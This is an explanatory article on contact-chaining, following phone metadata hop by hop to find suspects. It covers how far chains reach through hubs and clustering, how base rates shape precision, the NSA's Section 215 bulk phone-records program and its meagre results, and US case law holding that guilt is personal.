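# Guilt by association through network contact-chaining, before and after machine learning

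## What is contact-chaining, and when does association become suspicion?

Contact-chaining is an investigative method that starts from one known person, phone number or account and follows records of contact outward to other people. The classic records are phone calls, but investigators also use joint arrests, shared photographs and links between online accounts. A detective can do this by hand from a phone bill. The best-known large-scale use of contact-chaining was the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) search of domestic phone records, which became public in June 2013 through leaks by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Police forces reason similarly when they enter people in gang databases as associates of known members, and when they rank people by the arrests they share with others. More recently, investigators have used statistical models, and then large language models (AI systems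 trained on text that can read, summarise and reason over documents), to help find and interpret the links.

Contact-chaining is controversial because it can put people under suspicion because of whom they know rather than anything they did. How serious this is depends largely on how many people a chain reaches and what happens to those who turn out to be irrelevant.

### A chain of two hops

Suppose police in a town suspect Adam of selling stolen cars and obtain a month of his phone records. The records list which numbers were in touch, when, and for how long. Such information about a communication, but not its content, is called metadata, and a phone company's entry for a single call is a call detail record. That month Adam exchanged calls with his sister Beth, his friend Carl, and Dina, who answers the phone at a garage. The police then pull the records of those three. Beth had also talked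 to her colleague Evan, Carl had talked to Farah, and Dina had taken calls from two customers, George and Helen.

In a network diagram, each person is a node and each recorded contact is a link. Strictly, each node is a phone number, and someone still has to work out who uses it. Adam is the seed, where the chain starts. Beth, Carl and Dina are one hop from him, and Evan, Farah, George and Helen are two hops away. A two-hop chain from Adam therefore reaches all seven others, and each further hop would multiply the number again.

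Suppose that Farah steals the cars and Carl carries messages between her and Adam. The chain has reached both of them, as the police wanted, but it has also reached five people with no part in the business. Three of those five are there only because Adam's car needed a repair. Dina is a small hub, a node with very many contacts. A real garage would have hundreds of customers, all of them two hops from Adam. Without Dina, the chain shrinks to four people, two of whom are involved. Similarly, the NSA's technical staff could remove "high volume" numbers from the phone records before analysts searched them, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a US federal watchdog. But if the stolen cars had passed through the garage, leaving Dina out would have removed a link the police needed.

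Much also depends on what counts as a link. The NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) gives an example in which a suspect's phone with a Washington area code calls a number in the 301 area, one hop away, and that number calls another in the 410 area, two hops away. Only the calls count as links there. The House of Representatives' report on the 2015 law behind that system, quoted by the blog emptywheel in *NSA Privacy Officer Rebecca Richards Explains What Connection Chaining Is!* (2016), ruled out several looser connections, including an entry in someone's contact list, use of the same wireless router, similar calling patterns, and mere proximity to another person's device. Other kinds of chaining accept connections this loose, and the looser the link, the less can be inferred from it about the two people it connects.

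### What investigators want from it

A committee of the US National Academies, in *Use Cases and Use Case Categories*, asked NSA briefers how analysts use communications metadata. The briefers described three uses that they said account for most of the work. Their scenarios are hypothetical and came from an agency that relies on the method, so they are better evidence of why analysts use it than of how often it works.

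The committee illustrated contact-chaining with an example about Somali pirates. An analyst displays every call to or from target A over the past 18 days, then does the same for target B, who talks to A often. Three people not yet known to be targets have been in touch with both. The analyst queries one of them, C, and finds calls to other known pirates as well, so C may be the missing connection between two groups. C draws attention because of several links to several suspects, rather than a single call. The committee expected the analyst to discard many other contacts, such as calls to a car mechanic, an IT help desk or an automated weather report, though it allowed that some might matter later.

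Finding alternate identifiers means noticing that a suspect has changed phone or email address. In the committee's example, a cyber-criminal drops an old email account and opens one with a different provider, but still writes to the same people. An analyst who doesn't know the new address can go from the old one to its contacts, then to their other contacts, and look for an address that shares many of the same correspondents. This works only if somebody has collected the records of people who were not targets at the time. If analysts match a new phone to the wrong person, as emptywheel pointed out about the NSA's system, the next query returns the records of people with no connection to the suspect.

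Triage is the sorting of a list of numbers or addresses by how dangerous their owners might be. After a bombing, investigators may have only a suspect's email address. Stored metadata lets them look up at once who has been in touch with it and which other accounts the suspect probably used. Collection that began that day would yield only future messages. Likewise, if the pirates A and B stopped calling C before anyone took an interest in them, watching A and B from now on will not reveal C. The usefulness of old records is the main argument for collecting them in bulk, and it is why most of the people in such a collection are bystanders.

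The National Academies committee flagged a variation called reverse targeting as especially troubling for privacy. Analysts query each of a suspect's contacts to find the suspect's new phone, and are interested in those people only because they talk to the suspect. Some US legal authorities forbid this.

### Why a link is evidence, and why it is weak

Paying attention to contacts is reasonable up to a point. People tend to resemble those they spend time with in age, work, neighbourhood and habits, including lawbreaking. Conspirators also have to communicate. Someone who has been in touch with a member of a car-theft ring is therefore more likely to belong to it than a stranger picked at random.

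But a criminal's contact can be likelier than a stranger to be involved in crime and still be very unlikely to be involved. Nearly all of a criminal's calls may be to relatives, employers and garages, and the metadata for a conspiratorial call can look just like the metadata for a birthday call. Careful conspirators also avoid the contacts that would give them away. Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, used public data to map part of the network around the 19 dead hijackers of September 11, and observed that analysing such a network after the event is fairly easy, while mapping one in order to prevent a crime is much harder. After an attack, the investigator knows who the hijackers were and can look for their contacts. Before one, the investigator has to work from a contact to a possible hijacker, and the great majority of people examined along the way have no part in a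 plot.

Suppose the town has 10,000 people besides Adam, and ten of them are his accomplices. A chain from Adam reaches nine of the accomplices and 100 other people.

The base rate is the share of the population that the search is meant to find, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. Recall is the share of those people that the method flags, 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people that the method flags, 100 out of 9,990, or about 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people that the search is meant to find, 9 out of 109, or about 8 percent.

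So the chain has done something useful. A person on the list is some eighty times likelier to be an accomplice than a random resident. The list is also wrong about eleven names in every twelve. A police chief who reported that the method "finds 90 percent of the gang and wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people" would be telling the truth, and most listeners would come away thinking that anyone on the list was probably guilty. The four quantities fit together in one formula, a form of Bayes' rule:

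precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed and only the number of accomplices in the town changes, precision moves a long way:

| Accomplices among 10,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1 percent) | 9 | 100 | 8 percent |
| 100 (1 percent) | 90 | 99 | 48 percent |
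| 1,000 (10 percent) | 900 | 90 | 91 percent |

The same arithmetic governs any screening test. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee attributed a test's errors to its accuracy, the threshold for calling a result positive, and the base rate. In contact-chaining, the number of hops and the number of calls that count as a link are both thresholds. According to an appendix to the report, if one employee in a thousand or fewer is a spy, a polygraph would wrongly flag at least hundreds of honest people for each spy it caught, even under optimistic assumptions about the test.

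Requiring more coincidences before flagging anyone can still produce many false alerts if a system checks enough indicators. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks everyone against 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person matches by chance half a percent of the time, and flags anybody with at least 15 matches. The probability of matching 15 indicators named in advance is around 3 in 10^35, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and about 0.0226 percent of innocent people reach 15, which would produce some 226 false alerts in a city of a million. If the city had ten real targets and the system caught them all, only about 4 percent of the people flagged would be real targets. Pollanen's basic model treats the indicators as independent, and Pollanen argues that correlated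 indicators make the problem worse.

Courts do not always consider the base rate. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the EU's Court of Justice for not addressing it in a ruling on the screening of airline passenger records.

### Leads and labels

Whether 8 percent precision is good or bad depends on what the police do with the list. A lead is a link that prompts further checking and has no consequence by itself. An officer who treats the 109 names as leads finds that Beth is Adam's sister and Dina works at a garage, and drops them both. If a second check clears 99 of every 100 innocent people and keeps nine of every ten accomplices, the list falls to about nine names, eight of them right. The second check has to be independent of the first. A photograph of Beth with Adam at a family wedding, for example, confirms the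 link but adds almost no evidence about the cars.

An association label is a lasting record that a person belongs to, or has links with, a suspect group, and others may act on it. Suppose the officer files all 109 people as "associates of a car-theft ring". Two years later another officer stops Beth for a broken tail light, sees the entry, and calls for backup. The entry is accurate in a sense, since Beth does associate with Adam. But the second officer cannot see that the link was a sister's phone call, and will reasonably assume that a colleague had grounds for the entry. This problem is acute in gang databases.

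Association can easily become suspicion without anyone deciding that it should. The NSA had to delete phone records after five years, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported, but that limit did not apply to any record that had turned up in an analyst's contact-chaining query.

An association can also supply the grounds for the next search. Before NSA analysts could use a number as a seed, a designated official had to find reasonable articulable suspicion, meaning specific, stated facts suggesting that the number was associated with a terrorist organisation. For example, the Board said it would be enough to have intelligence reports that a person had exchanged emails with a known terrorism suspect in furtherance of terrorist activity, together with a report of that person's phone number. Contact alone does not fit this example, because the emails had to further terrorism.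 Still, the person's link to a suspect has become the starting point of a new chain, and that person's relatives and garage are one hop from the seed.

### "Guilt is personal"

American law has a settled principle against punishing people for their associations. In 1920 Charles Evans Hughes, a lawyer who later became Chief Justice, expressed it as the principle that guilt is personal when he protested against the New York Assembly's suspension of five Socialist members, according to *Guilt By Association*. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the phrase in *Scales v. United States* (1961). It held that if someone is to be punished because of a relationship to other people's crimes, that relationship must be substantial. Membership of an organisation that advocated violent revolution could be a crime only for an active member who knew of that aim and specifically intended to bring it about. Junius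 Scales, a Communist Party member, still lost his case, and served 15 months of a six-year sentence before President Kennedy commuted it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States*.

Later cases extended the idea beyond criminal punishment. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin also frisked all the customers, and found heroin on one, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because a person's "mere propinquity" to suspects does not give probable cause; police need grounds to suspect that person in particular. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won damages from participants in a civil rights boycott that included some violence. The Court held that merely belonging to a group with some violent members does not make a person liable for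 damages. For membership to create liability, the group itself must have had unlawful goals, and the individual must have specifically intended to further them.

The Court limited this principle in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). An officer stopped a car at 3:16 in the morning and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the rear armrest. None of the three men inside would say who owned the drugs or the cash, so the officer arrested all three. A unanimous Court upheld the arrest of Joseph Pringle, the front-seat passenger, reasoning that three men in a small car with drugs and cash, unlike strangers in a tavern, were probably engaged in a common enterprise. Pringle then confessed and said the other two had known nothing, and the police released them.

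All four cases concern something the state did to a person: a prison sentence, a search, an award of damages, an arrest. An analyst who looks up a phone number does none of these, so the principle barely applies to a lead. It is harder to say how the principle applies to an association label. Recording the label deprives no one of anything, but by the time it contributes to a search or an arrest, the phone call behind it may be years old and the officer who understood it may have retired.

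## How many people does a chain reach?

Adam's chain reached only seven people in two hops because he had three contacts and they had one or two more each. Real phone users have dozens, and every hop multiplies them. If each person on a chain has k contacts whom the chain has not yet reached, the first hop adds k people, the second adds k × k, and hop h adds k^h. Counting the seed, a chain of h hops reaches this many people:

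1 + k + k² + … + k^h = (k^(h+1) − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board illustrated the NSA's phone-record searches by assuming that each number has 75 new contacts (k = 75). One seed leads to 75 numbers at the first hop, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third, so about 99 percent of the numbers on a three-hop chain are at the last hop. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012, and the Board estimated that three hops from each would bring in records involving over 120 million telephone numbers.

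A three-hop count leaves some people out, because an analyst who opens the complete calling records of a third-hop number also sees whom that number called. The Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler (2013) suggested in *MetaPhone*, a series of blog posts on phone metadata, that these extra numbers explain a widely cited figure of 2.5 million numbers per seed. If each number has 40 contacts, three hops lead to 64,000 numbers, and their records list up to 2.56 million.

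The 120 million figure is an estimate of what the court orders allowed, and the NSA's practice appears to have been narrower. According to *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* (2016), an article based almost entirely on declassified documents, the agency's counterterrorism branch limited analysts to two hops unless a manager approved a third. Many numbers in the chains were foreign, and the Board's estimate was based on an automated system that the NSA never got to work. If each number has 75 contacts, two hops from 300 seeds add about 1.7 million numbers.

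emptywheel's *PCLOB Estimates 120 Million Phone Numbers in Corporate Store* (2014) noted that the Board's multiplication also makes no allowance for contacts that people have in common, and that some people use several numbers over five years. But the estimate could be too low, because the NSA had approved far more seeds in earlier years, some 27,000 in 2008, and busy numbers left in the data could make a chain much larger.

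### Shared friends and shared numbers

The formula eventually overestimates how many people a chain reaches. With k = 75, it gives 32 million more people at the fourth hop and 2.4 billion at the fifth, several times the population of the United States. Well before that, chains start leading back to people already reached, because friends tend to know each other.

Network researchers measure this overlap with the clustering coefficient, the probability that two contacts of the same person are also in contact with each other. Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age*, found an average of 0.16 among 1.4 million customers of a mobile phone company. In a random network with the same number of people and links, it would be about 40,000 times smaller. If everyone in the Board's illustration has 75 contacts in total and the coefficient is 0.16,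 about 12 of each first-hop person's contacts are already contacts of the seed, and one more is the seed. Each first-hop person then adds about 62 new people, so the second hop adds at most about 4,700 people instead of 5,625, and the third fewer than 300,000 instead of 421,875.

Hubs have the opposite effect, and it can be far larger. Imagine a big network in which 99 of every 100 numbers have 10 contacts each and the remaining one is a hub with 1,000. The average is about 20, so the formula predicts 20 × 20 = 400 people at the second hop. But hubs account for half of all link ends, so about five of an ordinary person's ten contacts will be hubs. Those five lead to some 5,000 people and the other five to 45. The second hop is more than twelve times as large as predicted because the chain follows calls, which lead disproportionately to busy numbers.

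Radaelli and colleagues measured the effects of hop count and time window together, using real call and text records. They treated a random 1 percent of the customers as seeds and calculated the share of all links in the network that an investigator would see. With a month of records, two hops exposed 46 percent of the links and three hops exposed 98 percent. With a week of records, the figures were 32 and 84 percent, so shortening the window reduced exposure, but by less than dropping a hop.

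A rough calculation suggests how much the hubs contributed. The data contained 6 million links, or about 8.6 contacts per customer. Under a two-hop rule, an investigator sees a link if either person is a seed or has a seed among their contacts. If everyone had exactly 8.6 contacts and no contacts in common, a seed among any of about 17 people would expose a given link, and the chance of at least one seed among them would be 1 − 0.99^17, or 16 percent. The measured share was nearly three times that, even though clustering lowered it. The experiment used 14,000 seeds, far more than the NSA used, and covered only calls within one company. It is good evidence about the shape of a phone network but does not measure the reach of a single seed.

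At one hop, the number of people reached can be estimated from how many contacts people have, because the shape of the network hardly matters. *Detrimental Network Effects in Privacy* (2018), a later version of the paper, used this to correctly estimate how many Facebook accounts the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica observed in 2014.

### The MetaPhone study

To study how far contact chains reach through ordinary Americans' phones, Mayer and Mutchler built MetaPhone, an Android app that volunteers installed to share their call and text logs. By December 2013, several hundred people had taken part. Only one pair of them had ever called each other, so the researchers expected the call network to be in unconnected pieces.

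Over 90 percent of the volunteers belonged to a single connected network. Within it, the average volunteer was within two hops of more than 10 percent of the others and within four hops of more than 65 percent. The volunteers had few mutual friends, but many had been in contact with the same phone numbers. T-Mobile's voicemail system alone linked 17.5 percent of them, and T-Mobile had over 45 million subscribers. Skype calls came from a small set of shared numbers, Google phoned people to verify their accounts, and telemarketers phoned large numbers of people. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has called such numbers "pizza nodes", after the neighbourhood pizza parlour, according to Boing Boing (2016).

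Estimating the reach of three hops was harder because the researchers had no records for the people the volunteers had called, so they ran a simulation. Ten thousand times, they picked a volunteer as the seed and followed two further hops through any hub that volunteer had called. When a contact was an unknown person, they substituted another random volunteer half the time and followed that volunteer's calls to hubs. Most of the volunteers were consistently within three hops of the seed. Mayer and Mutchler cautioned that their volunteers did not represent the country and that real seeds might behave differently. They also acknowledged that the NSA might be removing hubs, in which case the actual reach would be much smaller.

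The final paper, written with the computer scientist John Mitchell, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. Hines reports in *Study Reveals Exactly How Easy It Is for the NSA to Spy* that the study by then had 823 volunteers, more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. Extrapolating from these, the researchers concluded that until 2013 the rules had given analysts legal access to the phone records of most of the US population. They also estimated that one seed would still lead to about 25,000 subscribers with two hops, an 18-month window and the national hubs removed from the network, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016).

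That is more than four times the Board's 5,625, and corresponds to about 158 new contacts per person rather than 75. Removing national hubs still leaves local ones, such as the pizza parlour. The estimate is based on a small, self-selected group of Android users, as the researchers admitted, so its order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact number. Boing Boing's summary, that two hops from a suspect capture nearly everyone, is true only if the hubs are included.

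The researchers also tested a common defence of these programs, that phone records contain numbers and no names. In another of the *MetaPhone* posts (2013), Mayer and Mutchler looked up 5,000 random numbers from their data in three free directories (Yelp, Google Places and Facebook) and found names for 27.1 percent. For a sample of 100 numbers, they added Google searches, which took less than an hour, and found names for 73. Adding Intelius, a cheap commercial lookup service, raised the total to 91, though they found its results spottier than those from the free directories. The 2016 paper matched 32 percent of 30,000 numbers automatically, and 82 percent of a smaller sample when manual searches were added. Some of the names may have been wrong or out of date.

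Stanford researchers inferred from one volunteer's calls to a cardiologist, a drugstore and a heart monitor hotline that the volunteer probably had a heart rhythm disorder, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The two-hop rule could expose similar call records for all 25,000 subscribers.

### How much suspicion a link adds

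Suppose a country has 300 million phone numbers, and 3,000 of them belong to people plotting terrorism, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Investigators start with 300 seed numbers. Each seed has 75 contacts, and every other number on the chain has 75 new contacts. For simplicity, no number turns up twice.

Suppose too that a plotter is 100 times likelier than an innocent person to be one hop from a seed. This is the likelihood ratio of the link: how common the evidence is among the guilty, divided by how common it is among the innocent. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this:

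odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds that a random phone number belongs to a plotter are about 1 to 100,000. A link to a seed multiplies those odds by 100, to about 1 to 1,000. The first hop from 300 seeds contains 22,500 numbers, of which about 22 belong to plotters and the rest to innocent people. So although a link is strong evidence, about 99.9 percent of the people who have one are innocent.

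The hundredfold figure is an assumption. It is roughly what one would get if one seed in 13 were a plotter and one in 75 of a plotter's contacts were another plotter. Reasonable articulable suspicion is a low enough standard that many seeds could be mistakes. If every seed were a plotter, the likelihood ratio would be over 1,000, but 74 of every 75 first-hop numbers would still belong to innocent people.

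The second hop is weaker because the person in the middle is almost certainly innocent. Of the first-hop people, 1 in 1,000 is a plotter, with one plotter among 75 contacts. The other 999 are innocent, and suppose that plotters are as rare among their contacts as in the whole population. The chance that a second-hop number belongs to a plotter is then

(1/1,000 × 1/75) + (999/1,000 × 1/100,000) ≈ 1/43,000

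This is only 2.3 times the base rate. Repeating the step for the third hop gives about 1 in 97,000, 3 percent above the base rate.

| Hop | Numbers added | Likelihood ratio | Plotters among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,500 | 100 | 22 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,687,500 | 2.3 | 39 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 3 | 126,562,500 | 1.03 | 1,305 | 1 in 97,000 |

The third hop contains 1,305 plotters, mostly because it is so large. An investigator who drew as many numbers at random would expect to find 1,266.

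In real life the suspicion probably fades more slowly. A suspect's innocent cousin may well know the suspect's friends, so plotters will be somewhat more common around the cousin than around a stranger. But the country has only 3,000 plotters, so however people are connected, plotters can be at most one in about 560 of the people at the second hop, even if all of them are there. If all of them were at the third hop, they would be one in about 42,000.

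### Making the list shorter

Investigators can shrink a chain in several ways, and stopping it from passing through hubs removes the most people. NSA engineers began doing this in January 2004 with a "defeat list" of numbers that had little analytic value and slowed the system down, according to an internal review quoted in emptywheel's *Three-Hopping the Corporate Store, in Theory*. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) proposes a fixed rule: a number with more than d contacts appears in the results, but the search does not continue to its contacts. In the imaginary network with one hub in every 100 numbers, this rule would cut an ordinary seed's second hop from about 5,000 people to 45.

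Mutchler considered a step like this essential, telling Hines that hubs make limits on hops "mostly useless". But some hubs matter to the case, as Adam's garage might. Under the fixed rule, the investigator can still see that Adam called the garage, and can start a new chain from it if there is reason to. The NSA's defeat list depended on the judgment of technical staff, who, as emptywheel pointed out, had less oversight than the analysts. The agency also had a motive to leave hubs in, since any record that came up in a query was exempt from most of the restrictions on the main database.

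Another way is to require more than one call. Mayer and Mutchler inferred from the court's orders that one call in five years was enough to make a hop. An investigator could require three calls, or calls in both directions. That would exclude wrong numbers, as well as most telemarketers, who rarely get called back, and voicemail systems, which only receive calls. It would leave the people the suspect talks to most, who are mainly family, friends and colleagues. Any such test would keep Adam's sister Beth but miss an accomplice who phoned once to confirm a delivery.

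A better test is whether a number has been in contact with two seeds. An NSA employee demonstrated this on *60 Minutes* in December 2013 by picking out the mostly masked Somali phone numbers that several targets had in common.

Keeping only numbers in contact with at least two seeds can greatly raise precision. Consider the same 300 seeds, with 75 contacts each among 300 million numbers. If innocent people's contacts fell at random, any two seeds would share an average of 75 × 75 ÷ 300,000,000, or about 0.00002, innocent contacts. Across the 44,850 pairs of seeds, that comes to about 0.84 innocent numbers. If five of the 22 plotters at the first hop have also been in touch with a second seed, which is plausible because plotters work together, the list shrinks from 22,500 numbers to about six, five of which belong to plotters. Precision rises from 0.1 percent to about 86 percent.

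That result assumes the seeds have no innocent contacts in common, but real suspects often do. Two men from the same town may share a landlord, an uncle and a taxi firm. If 1 percent of the innocent first-hop people know two seeds for reasons like these, they add 225 names to the five plotters, and precision falls to about 2 percent. Pollanen raised this problem of correlated indicators, in which a second link is much weaker evidence when the first already made it likely. Two percent is still about twenty times the precision of a single link, and 230 names are few enough for investigators to check by hand.

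Extending the rule to the second hop makes sense only after removing the hubs. In MetaPhone, 17.5 percent of the volunteers had called the same voicemail system. If the same share of the seeds had called it, every one of its millions of users would be within two hops of about 52 seeds.

The two-seed rule also lowers recall. In the example, it discards 17 of the 22 plotters the first hop found, including any courier who took care to deal with only one member of the group.

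## What did the NSA's chaining of phone records find?

The NSA chained Americans' phone records from late 2001 until 2018 or early 2019 and found little of value. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviewed the original program's claimed successes and found one case in which the program had arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego man who had sent money to a Somali militant group. A narrower program replaced the original in 2015 and gave the FBI new information twice in about four years.

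### From the phone company to the analyst

President George W. Bush authorised the collection in October 2001 without a court order. After the *New York Times* revealed the administration's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, a phone company became uneasy about supplying records on the president's authority alone, as Landau and Lubin recount in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (2020). The government then turned to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret. In May 2006 the court approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The judge gave no written reasons, and the court renewed its approval about every 90 days.

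Every day, certain phone companies sent the NSA their new call detail records, mostly for calls within the United States. The companies removed cell tower locations at the NSA's request. Technicians converted the records to a common format and stored them, and no one ever looked at the vast majority of them.

To search the phone records, an analyst needed a seed number that one of 22 designated officials had approved as meeting the standard of reasonable articulable suspicion. The court never defined what made a number "associated with" a terrorist organisation, so the NSA wrote its own criteria. An approval lasted a year, or six months if the number's user was probably American. Officials could not approve an American's number solely because of activity protected by the First Amendment, but attending a rally, worshipping at a particular place or buying a particular book could count towards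 suspicion alongside other grounds.

The analyst then entered the seed and could follow its contacts out to three hops, the software's limit. The government had asked the court for three hops, one more than for email records. It argued that email includes a lot of spam, whereas a telephone "does not lend itself to simultaneous contact with large numbers of individuals". That argument fails for telemarketers and voicemail systems, which appear in the MetaPhone data and each connect with many people.

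In 2012 the court approved an automated version. The system would periodically run every approved seed out to three hops and put all the results in a repository called the corporate store. Analysts could search the store for any number without reasonable articulable suspicion, as long as they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose, and could combine its records with data from other programs. The court did not require a log of these searches. The NSA never got the automation to work, but analysts had much the same freedom with the results of manual queries. The suspicion standard therefore stopped protecting people once a chain reached them, which could happen to someone three calls away from a suspect.

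When analysts found something of interest, the NSA reported it to the FBI or another agency. If the information concerned an American, a senior official first had to decide that it related to counterterrorism and that the recipient needed it to understand the rest of the report. Between May 2006 and May 2009 the NSA issued 277 such reports, which contained about 2,900 phone numbers.

### The alert list

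Government lawyers called the suspicion standard the "cornerstone" of the program's privacy rules. In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that the NSA had been bypassing it every day. The agency kept an alert list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers that interested its analysts, and a computer compared the list with each new batch of records from the phone companies. Fewer than 2,000 of the numbers had met the standard. When a number matched, the system notified analysts, but it did not build chains from unapproved numbers.

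The NSA started the list under the president's program, before the court's rules existed, and kept it running afterwards. It told the court it had understood the rules to cover only "archived" records, not records on their way into the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

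The agency's review then uncovered another automated tool that searched the records without approved seeds. Analysts had made similar mistakes by hand. In April 2008, 31 of them had searched the database without realising it, and after retraining and a software change, two analysts searched it using 280 unapproved foreign numbers. The NSA had also put the results of some queries, including information about Americans, in a database that other agencies could open. Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital, but for six months analysts had to get the court's approval for each seed.

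The NSA checked the 275 reports it had issued by then and found that the alert list had prompted 31 of them, but that none resulted from a query of an unapproved number. The agency was reviewing itself, though the Board later saw no sign of deliberate misuse. From late 2009 to late 2013, the violations were mostly isolated. In one of the two larger ones, technicians found nearly 3,000 files of records kept past the five-year limit. In the other, a phone company sent the NSA a large quantity of customers' credit card numbers.

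### Twelve success stories

The FBI could already get a suspect's phone records with a subpoena or a national security letter, a written demand that needs no judge's approval. The case for the bulk program was that it was faster, went back further, and showed more than a suspect's direct contacts. Suppose suspect A often calls D, E and F. A subpoena for A's records would show all three numbers but give no reason to investigate one before another. With the second hop, which adds the calls made and received by D, E and F, an analyst can see that E and F call each other whenever one of them has been in touch with A, while D has no link to A's other contacts. The analyst would therefore investigate E and F first. Without the program, an investigator short of time might never have requested their records.

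After the Snowden leaks, officials compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism events to which the NSA's surveillance programs had contributed. By December 2013, Landau and Lubin note, Alexander was claiming a role for the phone records in only eight. The Board counted twelve, examined each using classified material, and sorted them by what the records had achieved. Some cases appear more than once:

| What the phone records did | Cases |
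|---|---|
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

In the best-known case, Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA discovered the plot by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI identified Zazi with a national security letter. The phone records added one number the FBI did not have, but it belonged to Zazi's accomplice Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. The NSA's numbers matched what the FBI had obtained by other means in both an early-stage plot against the New York Stock Exchange and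 the case of David Headley, who helped organise the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

The one arguable discovery was Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number was indirectly connected to a Somali number associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI found that it belonged to Moalin, whom it had investigated years earlier and dropped for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 Moalin and three others were convicted of supporting al-Shabaab. The case involved $10,900, according to Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020), and none of the four was charged with planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other open investigations. The NSA was already tracking the Somali number, so it could probably have found the connection without collecting everybody's records.

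The Board's count probably overstates the program's value, since officials chose the cases, though it also leaves out whatever small help the other reports gave. Still, 2,900 phone numbers in three years and one arguable discovery in seven years are roughly what one would expect from the base rates. Chaining produces a long list of contacts, and most of those worth pursuing are people the FBI is already watching.

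Officials also argued that the program could have exposed a September 11 hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA was listening to the calls but did not have the caller's number. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, later said that a search of the bulk records would have revealed the San Diego number. The Board agreed that the number would have been useful, but pointed out that the NSA knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked phone companies who had called it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa and did not tell the FBI.

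### The courts and Congress

A majority of the Board concluded that the program was illegal. Section 215 covered records relevant to an investigation, and almost none of these records had a connection to any investigation when the NSA received them. The government answered that all of them were relevant because contact-chaining works only if the NSA can search the whole collection. The Board considered this circular, since it would make any large enough collection relevant. The majority also objected that the law let the FBI obtain existing records, while the program had companies send future ones to the NSA every day.

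Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed that the program was illegal, but all five agreed that it was constitutional under existing Supreme Court precedent. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court held that the government does not conduct a search when it records the numbers a person dials, because the caller has already given them to the phone company.

In January 2014 President Barack Obama limited queries to two hops and required the court's approval for each seed, except in an emergency. A federal appeals court in New York ruled the bulk program unlawful in May 2015, and Congress replaced it the next month with the USA Freedom Act.

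In September 2020, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, ruled on the appeal of Moalin, the one person the program arguably discovered. According to the court staff's summary in Docket Alarm's *United States v. Moalin*, the court held that the government had to show that records were relevant to a particular investigation before collecting them, so the program had broken the law. EPIC's *Appeals Court* (2020), a notice from a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, describes the program as "likely unconstitutional", but the court did not decide that question. It upheld the convictions because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

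### Fourteen orders and 434 million records

Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept their own records. The government had to persuade the court of reasonable articulable suspicion about a particular seed. The NSA sent the seed to the companies and received its call records. It then sent them the first-hop numbers and received those numbers' records, which showed the second hop.

The NSA received far less than a copy of everyone's records, but the totals still alarmed people. According to PCLOB, it received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. There were only 14 court orders in 2018, but that year's records involved about 19 million phone numbers by the government's count.

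The totals are large partly because they include duplicates. If Adam and Beth use different phone companies, both companies may record the same call. The totals also count calls and texts rather than people, and an order can cover several months and a suspect with several phones. But a rough calculation shows that ordinary contacts cannot account for the numbers. Suppose a seed has 75 contacts, each making or receiving 20 calls and texts a day, and the companies supply a year of records. That is about 550,000 records, or 1.1 million if every call appears twice. The average in 2018 was 31 million per order. A single hub among the contacts, such as a business line handling 40,000 calls and texts a day, would add another 29 million if its records were also duplicated.

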